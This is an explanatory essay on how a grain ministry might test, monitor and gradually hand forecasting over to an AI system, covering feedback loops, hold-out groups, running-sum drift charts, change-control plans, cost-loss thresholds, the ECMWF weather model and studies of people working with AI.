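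When people act on a warning and the disaster does not happen, there is no record of what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a set of danger signs means a 40 per cent chance of a grain shortage, which an emergency purchase cuts to 10 per cent. One forecaster says 40 and another says 10. Their expected Brier scores are:

| Forecast | Ministry does nothing | Ministry buys grain |
|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 0.24 | 0.18 |
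| 10 per cent | 0.33 | 0.09 |

If the ministry acts on the warning, the forecaster who gave it scores twice as badly as the one whose forecast would have let the shortage happen. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this problem for medical alerts in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. The model stayed the same, but when its alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured share of cases it caught was off by about 40 per cent, and the measured share of its alerts that were correct was off by about 65 per cent.

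Retraining the AI on these records makes the problem worse. It would learn that a shortage follows the danger signs only 10 per cent of the time, and its next forecast would fall below the ministry's threshold. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) describes the same risk for a British heart disease score. Doctors prescribe statins to people with high scores, so a new score fitted to later records would underestimate the danger to similar patients.

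The ministry can avoid much of this by scoring the AI on events that the ministry's purchases barely affect. Buying grain can prevent a shortage at home, but it won't affect whether a supplier bans exports unless the ministry buys enough to move world prices. When the ministry needs forecasts of shortages, it can ask for one probability with a purchase and one without, an approach that *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends for hospitals. The ministry can then check only the forecast for the choice it made.

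Another option is to correct the scores afterwards. Ansari and colleagues estimate how many bad outcomes the alerts prevented and add them back, which recovered the model's true accuracy in their simulations. The correction requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works. It also assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both who gets treated and what happens to them, which cannot be tested. AI forecasters have no standard solution yet. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), lists feedback between forecasts and outcomes among the problems that need future work.

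### Leaving some decisions to the old procedure

The most direct remedy is to hide the AI's forecast from officials in a random share of decisions and let them decide as they did before. Because the selection is random, the difference in outcomes between decisions made with and without the forecast measures the forecast's effect. The decisions made without it also provide retraining data that the AI's forecasts haven't influenced. Looking only at warnings that officials ignored is not enough, because they probably had reasons for ignoring them.

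Suppose the chance of a shortage after a warning sign is 40 per cent under the old procedure and 10 per cent when officials follow the AI, and the ministry faces 40 such decisions a year. These are the requirements for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference:

| Share left to the old procedure | Decisions needed | Time needed | Extra shortages expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | about 58 | 17 months | about 9 |
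| One in ten | about 220 | 5½ years | about 7 |

Holding back fewer decisions seems kinder, but it mostly spreads the same harm over a longer period.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues nevertheless argue that it is often unethical not to hold back a group of cases. Without such a group, errors in the updated score affect everyone, so the total harm grows in proportion to the population. They prove that, under their assumptions, the harm grows only as the population to the power of two-thirds if the group is the right size. A population eight times as large would then have roughly four times the harm.

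Chislett and colleagues compare three ways of choosing which patients go without the score. A simple random sample gives the most reliable data, but the patients in it have not consented. Choosing whole hospitals at random lets each doctor treat all patients alike, but it makes care depend on where people live. Volunteers consent, but they tend to be unrepresentative, so the updated score may be less accurate for everyone else. Where going without the score could cause serious harm, Chislett and colleagues think even consent may not justify it.

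By that standard, the ministry should not choose its response to a possible famine at random. It could randomise only small purchases for which the AI's forecast is close to the threshold, say between 25 and 35 per cent. Officials are least sure what to do in those cases, so neither choice is clearly worse. But the results would not show how well the AI's strongest warnings work.

### Analysts who stop forecasting

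Asking the analysts to forecast a random share of ordinary questions avoids this problem, because the ministry can still use the AI's forecast for the purchase. The only drawback is the time it takes, which is less than seven hours a month for one analyst forecasting 20 questions at 20 minutes each.

These forecasts also keep the analysts in practice and preserve the shared thinking that Harford values. It is unclear how fast forecasters lose their skill, but a ministry that has not asked its analysts for a probability in three years cannot assume they are as good as they were in the trial. They may instead have improved by using AI tools of their own.

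Comparing the AI only with analysts can hide a decline in its accuracy if the analysts are getting worse too. If both Brier scores worsen by 0.02, the difference between them stays the same and the AI appears to be working as well as before. The ministry should therefore also compare both with a benchmark that does not depend on practice, such as a fixed formula based on past export restrictions.

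### A running-sum chart

If score differences arrive regularly, the ministry can watch them for a decline. An average over the whole record reacts slowly because years of good results outweigh a few bad months. Confidence sequences, which allow continuous checking, have the same problem. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends control charts, which factories have long used to separate ordinary variation from a real change. One type, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, adds up recent evidence of a decline and discards old evidence that all was well.

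Suppose the AI starts with a Brier advantage of 0.01 over the analysts, and the ministry wants to know if this flips to a disadvantage of 0.01. The standard deviation on one question is 0.09. The chart works like this:

1. It starts at zero. After each question, the ministry multiplies the AI's advantage by 0.02/0.09², or about 2.47, and subtracts the result. If the AI's score is worse than the analysts' by 0.12, the sum rises by 0.30.
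2. If the sum falls below zero, the ministry resets it to zero.
3. If the sum reaches 4, the ministry investigates.

While the AI is ahead, the sum drifts down by about 0.025 per question and keeps returning to zero. After the flip, it drifts up by the same amount. At that rate, reaching 4 takes about 160 questions (4/0.025), or eight months if 20 questions resolve each month. The average delay is nearer 130 questions because the sum can't fall below zero, but individual delays vary widely by chance.

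A lower threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms:

| Alarm threshold | Approximate delay | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 months | 13 months |
| 3 | 6 months | 3½ years |
| 4 | 8 months | 11 years |

These figures assume independent questions. If the AI's advantage disappears instead of reversing, the chart with a threshold of 4 takes about 370 questions, or a year and a half, to raise an alarm. If each question takes three months to resolve, the alarm for a full reversal comes 11 months after the AI got worse. By then, a vendor that updates its model twice a year would have replaced the faulty version.

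Some warning signs can be seen before outcomes are known. Feng and colleagues suggest similar charts for a model's inputs, which are available immediately. The ministry could also track how often the AI's forecasts exceed 30 per cent. At the hospitals that used Epic's model, the share of patients with alerts changed visibly within weeks of the first COVID-19 cases. A jump like that may be a correct response to a more dangerous world, so it is a reason to check the forecasts by hand but does not prove them wrong.

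### Updates approved in advance

Medical regulators also have to decide whether evidence about one version of an algorithm counts for the next. Feng and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required approved algorithms to stay "locked". That prevents harmful updates, but the model can become less accurate as conditions change.

The FDA now lets medical device manufacturers agree some updates with it in advance, so they don't need a new submission for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for a plan that describes the intended changes, sets out how they will be developed, tested and introduced, and assesses their effects. The FDA reviews this plan together with the original device. Some modifications still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI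 for Medical Devices*).

Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent, had one. The researchers found all four elements they looked for, including telling users about changes, in 72 per cent of those 43 plans. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues worry that such flexible rules could allow bias from retraining a model on outcomes it has already influenced.

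The ministry could write a similar plan into its contract. The vendor would list the changes it expects to make, such as a newer language model or a different search engine, and give notice of each one. The old and new versions would then answer the same questions for three months while the ministry kept using the old version's forecasts. If the two versions' forecasts typically differ by 5 percentage points, about 200 independent questions give an 80 per cent chance of showing that an equally good new version is at most 0.01 worse on the Brier score. The analysts would not need to answer these questions. The ministry would run a new trial against the analysts after any change outside the list, and also after a long series of permitted changes, because small losses add up.

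## Setting the threshold by the cost of errors

Tests of an AI forecaster conventionally allow a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and aim for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. By these standards, a café deciding how many sandwiches to make would need as many questions as a ministry deciding when to prepare for famine. But how much evidence the ministry needs depends on how much harm errors would do, how many decisions will follow the AI's forecasts, and whether the ministry can go back to its analysts.

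### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists have long used the cost-loss model to work out when a forecast is worth acting on. Protection costs C whether or not the event happens. Without protection, the event causes a loss of L. If the event has a probability of p, going without protection costs pL on average, so protection is worth buying when pL is greater than C, or

p > C / L

The ministry's 30 per cent rule suits a purchase that costs 30 million dollars and prevents a loss of 100 million. If cheaper storage cut the cost to 10 million, the ministry should buy whenever the probability is above 10 per cent. L includes only the loss that the purchase prevents, so if the 30-million-dollar purchase prevented only 50 million of the damage, the threshold would rise to 60 per cent.

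Since only errors that cross the threshold change a decision, a forecaster with a better Brier score can make worse decisions overall. Suppose protection costs 1 and an unprotected event costs 50, so the threshold is 2 per cent, and there are 1,000 decisions:

| Cases | True rate | AI's forecast | Human's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 100 | 5% | 1% | 5% |

The AI has the better expected Brier score (0.230 against 0.239) and log score (0.648 against 0.662) because it is exactly right in the 900 cases, where the human is 10 points too high. But both forecasts in those cases are far above 2 per cent, so both lead to protection. In the other 100 cases, the human's forecast leads to protection at a cost of 100. The AI's forecast leads to no protection, and the five events expected in those cases cost 250. Decisions based on the AI cost 1,150 in total, 150 more than decisions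 based on the human.

*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier study of a bakery, where AI support made next-day sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste but also lowered total sales. Sales may have fallen because the bakery baked fewer spare loaves and ran out more often.

### Murphy diagrams

With the same forecasts and the same loss of 50, the better forecaster changes with the cost of protection:

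| Cost of protection | Threshold | Total cost using the AI | Total cost using the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1,150 | 1,000 |
| 15 | 30% | 13,750 | 13,750 |
| 27.5 | 55% | 22,750 | 25,000 |
| 35 | 70% | 22,750 | 22,750 |

*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Murphy diagram, a graph named after Allan Murphy that makes this comparison at every threshold. At a threshold of θ, a forecaster gets a penalty of θ for protecting when nothing happens, 1 − θ for not protecting when the event happens, and zero otherwise. Each forecaster's curve shows the average penalty at each threshold, and lower is better. In the example, the human's curve is lower between 1 and 5 per cent, the AI's is lower between 50 and 60 per cent, and the two are identical everywhere else.

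The Brier score is twice the area under this curve, so it gives every threshold equal weight. The AI gains 0.0090 at thresholds between 50 and 60 per cent and loses 0.0002 between 1 and 5 per cent, for an overall lead of 0.0088. A user with a threshold of 2 per cent gets only the small loss.

Other proper scores weight the thresholds differently. Ehm and colleagues show that a forecaster whose curve is lower at every threshold has the better average on all these scores. When the curves cross, the winner can depend on the score. *Murphy Diagrams* (2017), which extends the method to measures of financial risk, notes that such a result may not help someone who has to choose. This is less of a problem for the ministry, which knows roughly where its threshold is. It still needs to check calibration separately, because, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out, the diagrams rank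 flawed forecasts lower but can't diagnose the flaws.

Comparing the forecasts at a single threshold also uses much less of the data. With a threshold of 30 per cent, the only informative questions are those on which the AI and the analysts fall on opposite sides of it. Where the AI would buy and the analysts would not, the AI makes the better decisions if bans follow more than 30 per cent of the time. If the true figure is 45 per cent, the ministry needs about 80 such disagreements for an 80 per cent chance of confirming that it is above 30. If one question in ten leads to such a disagreement, that takes about 800 questions. The ministry should probably compare the curves over a range such as 20 to 40 per cent, especially as its figures for cost and loss are estimates.

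### Handing over now or waiting

The ministry should hand forecasting over to the AI when the expected loss from doing so now is smaller than the expected loss from waiting for another batch of results. Handing over early risks worse decisions if the AI turns out to be less accurate than the human forecasters. Waiting means losing whatever the AI would have saved in the meantime, as well as paying for the trial.

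Suppose a first trial suggests that the AI would save $0.5 million per decision, with a standard error of $1 million. This result is far from statistically significant, but with a flat prior there is a 69 per cent chance that the AI is better. The ministry makes 40 decisions a year and could have a second, equally informative batch of results in six months.

If it waits, it will use the AI only if the combined estimate is still above zero. The expected saving on each later decision is then

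m × Φ(m/s) + s × φ(m/s)

where m is the present estimate of 0.5 million, s is the typical amount by which the new batch will move it (0.71 million), and Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. The result is 0.60 million. The extra 0.10 million comes from the chance to reject the AI if the new results are bad. But the ministry saves nothing on the 20 decisions it makes while it waits.

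| Decisions still to come | Hand over now, permanently | Wait six months, then decide | Hand over now, review in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 36 | 46 |
| 200 | 100 | 108 | 118 |
| 400 | 200 | 228 | 238 |

The figures are expected savings in millions of dollars. If the handover is permanent, waiting is better only when more than about 120 decisions remain. With fewer, the trial takes up too much of the time when the AI could be useful.

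In every row, a handover that the ministry can reverse is better than waiting. The ministry learns just as much, provided its analysts keep forecasting, and it expects to save 10 million in the meantime. Apart from the cost of switching, any positive estimate is enough to justify the handover. There is a 24 per cent chance that the ministry will return to its analysts after the second batch, so if going back costs 10 million, the expected saving falls by at most 2.4 million. Dismissing the analysts on the first day would be much more expensive, lowering the expected savings over the 200 decisions to come from 118 million to 100 million.

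If the AI really does save 1 million per decision, every six months of further testing costs 20 million. A ministry that insists on statistical significance ignores this cost, because it demands strong evidence for changing its procedure and none for keeping it.

That caution can still be right when one error could be enormous, because the bell curve in this calculation leaves out disasters too rare to score. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that, within the six months, the AI misses a crisis the analysts would have caught, and that the miss costs 2 billion dollars. The expected cost is 20 million dollars, twice what the ministry hoped to save.

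More testing can be worthwhile even when the AI looks worse. Suppose the ministry had estimated from the first trial that using the AI would lose 0.5 million per decision. It should then keep its analysts in charge, but with 200 decisions to come, a second batch would still be worth up to 18 million because the results might justify switching to the AI. The same calculation can set a non-inferiority margin. If using the AI saves 0.2 million in staff time per decision, the ministry can accept purchasing decisions that are worse by up to that amount.

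### Four stages and their evidence

The ministry can make most of the handover reversible by doing it in stages:

| Stage | What triggers a purchase | Evidence it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Silent parallel running | The analysts' forecast, made without seeing the AI's | Score differences, and the cost of the purchases each side would have made |
| Advice | The analysts' forecast, revised after seeing the AI's | Whether the AI improves the analysts' forecasts, and whether they improve on the AI's |
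| Default with override | The AI's forecast, unless an official steps in | Whether overrides help |
| Delegation | The AI's forecast | Actual costs, and faults that appear only in full use |

Silent running gives the cleanest comparison because neither side influences the other, but it can't show how officials will react to the AI's forecasts. At the advice stage, the analysts should record a probability before they see the AI's, or the ministry will lose its human baseline.

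If officials override one forecast in 20, 300 forecasts a year give only 15 overrides to score, which could be enough to detect a large benefit but not a modest one. The ministry could learn more by asking officials to record their own probability whenever they consider an override, even if they decide against it.

Different decisions can be at different stages. The ministry might let the AI decide on small purchases that can be resold within weeks, but only advise on the largest ones.

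### The European weather centre

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which works for 35 countries, has taken an AI model through the early stages in public. Its older system calculates the weather from the laws of physics, while the AI model was trained on records of past weather. ECMWF began publishing the AI model's test forecasts in October 2023, when the model was "barely a few months old" (ECMWF, 2023). In February 2025, it made the model an operational service with round-the-clock support, running "side by side" with the older system (ECMWF, 2025). In July, it added a version that produces 51 forecasts at a time to show the range of possible weather (ECMWF, 2025).

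Running both systems showed where each was better. Lang and Magnusson report in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that the 51-forecast version was up to 25 per cent better than its physics-based counterpart for the upper air, but worse for conditions higher still. Near the ground, it was better for temperature but worse for wind speed. When a storm in April 2025 brought up to 446 millimetres of rain in a day to the southern Alps, both systems forecast too little, and the AI's error seemed to be larger. Two weeks later, the AI forecast the temperatures in a French heatwave more accurately. A flood agency and an electricity company could sensibly prefer different systems, and ECMWF leaves that choice to its users.

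The comparison also depended on what ECMWF checked the forecasts against. For the first days of a forecast, the AI could look worse when Lang and Magnusson checked it against the physics-based system's own estimate of the weather. It no longer looked worse when they used readings from weather stations and balloons.

ECMWF could not simply retire its physics-based system if the AI's forecasts became better, because both start from the same estimate of current conditions, which combines an earlier short-range forecast with about 60 million observations. In May 2026, ECMWF upgraded the physics-based system, which changed the data that the AI models received. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) reports that the effect of the upgrade prompted ECMWF to stop running other developers' AI models in real time. ECMWF retrained its own model to suit the new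 data, and reports that it now forecasts waves and snow cover better than the upgraded physics-based system (ECMWF, 2026). Even so, ECMWF's spring newsletter (ECMWF, 2026) describes its aim as combining the two approaches rather than replacing one with the other.

The grain ministry's AI could depend in the same way on the analysts it is being compared with, if it uses their reports. The ministry also can't gather evidence as fast as ECMWF. The AI weather model runs every six hours, or about 1,460 times a year, and each forecast can soon be checked against the actual weather.

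### People and AI together

The advice and override stages make most sense if people and an AI together do better than either alone, but experiments do not support this as a general rule. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations of performance, but fell 0.23 short of whichever of the two was better alone.

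The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat them by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, an AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations they studied, a person made the final decision, as an official with the power to override an AI would.

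*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the same pattern with newer AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better of the two. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. It may also be slightly too large, since the better of two measured scores is often higher partly by chance. If people and the AI were equally good and each score came from 50 people, chance would add about 0.08 to the shortfall. Combinations did better when people and the AI handled different parts of the task, though this may reflect other features of those experiments. The ministry could try dividing the work this way, with the AI watching every supplier while analysts call their contacts at the ports.

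Results on forecasting are mixed. *AI-augmented predictions* found that, leaving out one unusual question, an AI assistant designed for superforecasting made people 41 per cent more accurate, and a "noisy" assistant made them 29 per cent more accurate. Both gains are relative to people with a weaker model that gave no forecasting advice, so they do not show that the people improved on the AI. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, compared people with and without AI on Polymarket questions:

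| Forecasters | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 0.055 |
| People alone | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 0.136, slightly better than people alone and far worse than the AI alone. The nine who used the AI as a check did worse than if they had answered 50 per cent every time. That should worry a ministry that plans to review forecasts by having someone glance at the AI's number. But this was a pilot with students and local adults, who each forecast about ten questions. Ming sorted them into groups afterwards, so luck may explain some of the gap between the two groups of nine.

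The ministry can also average the two forecasts without either side revising. By the same arithmetic as for the seven football models, the average beats both forecasters if the gap between their Brier scores is less than half the mean squared difference between their forecasts. If the AI and the analysts typically differ by 10 points, the gap has to be below 0.005. If superforecasters and the best AI systems are within 0.001 of each other, averaging would beat both as long as their forecasts typically differed by more than about 4.5 points.

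Averaging has sometimes worked. *AIA Forecaster* reports that its system did worse than market prices on one set of questions, but that combining the two beat the market. Csaszar and colleagues found no gain from any pairing of a person with a model, though they did not test people and models working together. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) explains why a gain is hard to count on before the AI's accuracy is known. If the AI's errors tend to be in the opposite direction to the human's, giving the AI a small weight is sure to help on average. If they tend to be in the same direction, a guaranteed gain requires a more accurate AI or a less accurate human. On forecasting benchmarks, the errors were in the same direction. Telling the models to look for factors that others may have missed reduced this overlap but did not reliably remove it.

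Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI. It quotes the company's chief executive, Warren Hatch, as saying that when data are sparse and conditions are changing, "machines are backward looking by definition". Good Judgment gives the example of 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank's collapse led futures markets to shift towards expecting the Federal Reserve to stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. However, this is a single episode, and it compares superforecasters with a market rather than with an AI.

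Some evidence suggests otherwise. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* describes a large retail experiment in which automated forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the horizon was short, while people added more in stable conditions over longer periods. But shops have plenty of sales data, so the experiment does not test Hatch's point about sparse data. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, now thinks hard-to-quantify judgement matters less than he once believed, because an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour.

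While the AI and the analysts are about equally good, the safest way for the ministry to combine their forecasts is probably a simple average. The ministry should give officials the final say on accuracy grounds only if their recorded revisions or overrides improve the score.

### Reasons that accuracy does not settle

The ministry's 30 per cent threshold depends on how it weighs hungry households against public money, and the losses fall on different people. That is a political judgement, which the ministry can't derive from a forecasting record, and greater accuracy doesn't give an AI a better claim to make it.

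When a purchase goes wrong, a parliament can question the minister, and the minister can question the analysts. Nobody can hold an AI responsible like this, so if the ministry delegates the decision to one, a named official has to answer for relying on it. Human review may not provide enough accountability, because officials may get more blame for wrongly overriding the AI than for wrongly following it, and would then tend to approve whatever it recommends. The ministry can reduce that pressure by judging overrides on their whole record instead of on single outcomes.

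Officials also have to explain their decisions. De Neufville points out that a probability alone is of limited use to people who need to know why something is likely and what would change that. He expects AI to help because it can answer follow-up questions that would take a human team too long.

Alexander suggests that people who find "11 per cent" falsely precise from a human forecaster will believe it from an AI, and may be less likely to suspect the AI of political bias. But public trust would not make relying on the AI legitimate if it reflected the opinions of the company that built it or the government that regulated it. Harford worries about accurate forecasts from systems that very powerful companies control, because predictions are often attempts to shape the future.

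Delegation would also end the shared thinking that Harford values in forecasting. He cites research by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. The ministry could keep some shared thinking by having officials and analysts work through a few scenarios together each year, even if the AI's forecasts trigger the purchases.

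The ministry can put a price on some of these reasons. If it values its analysts' discussions at 2 million dollars a year and makes 40 decisions a year, an AI that ends those discussions has to save an average of at least 50,000 dollars per decision to break even. Other reasons set fixed limits. If the law requires an official to approve each purchase, the ministry can't fully delegate to the AI, however accurate or cost-saving it is.
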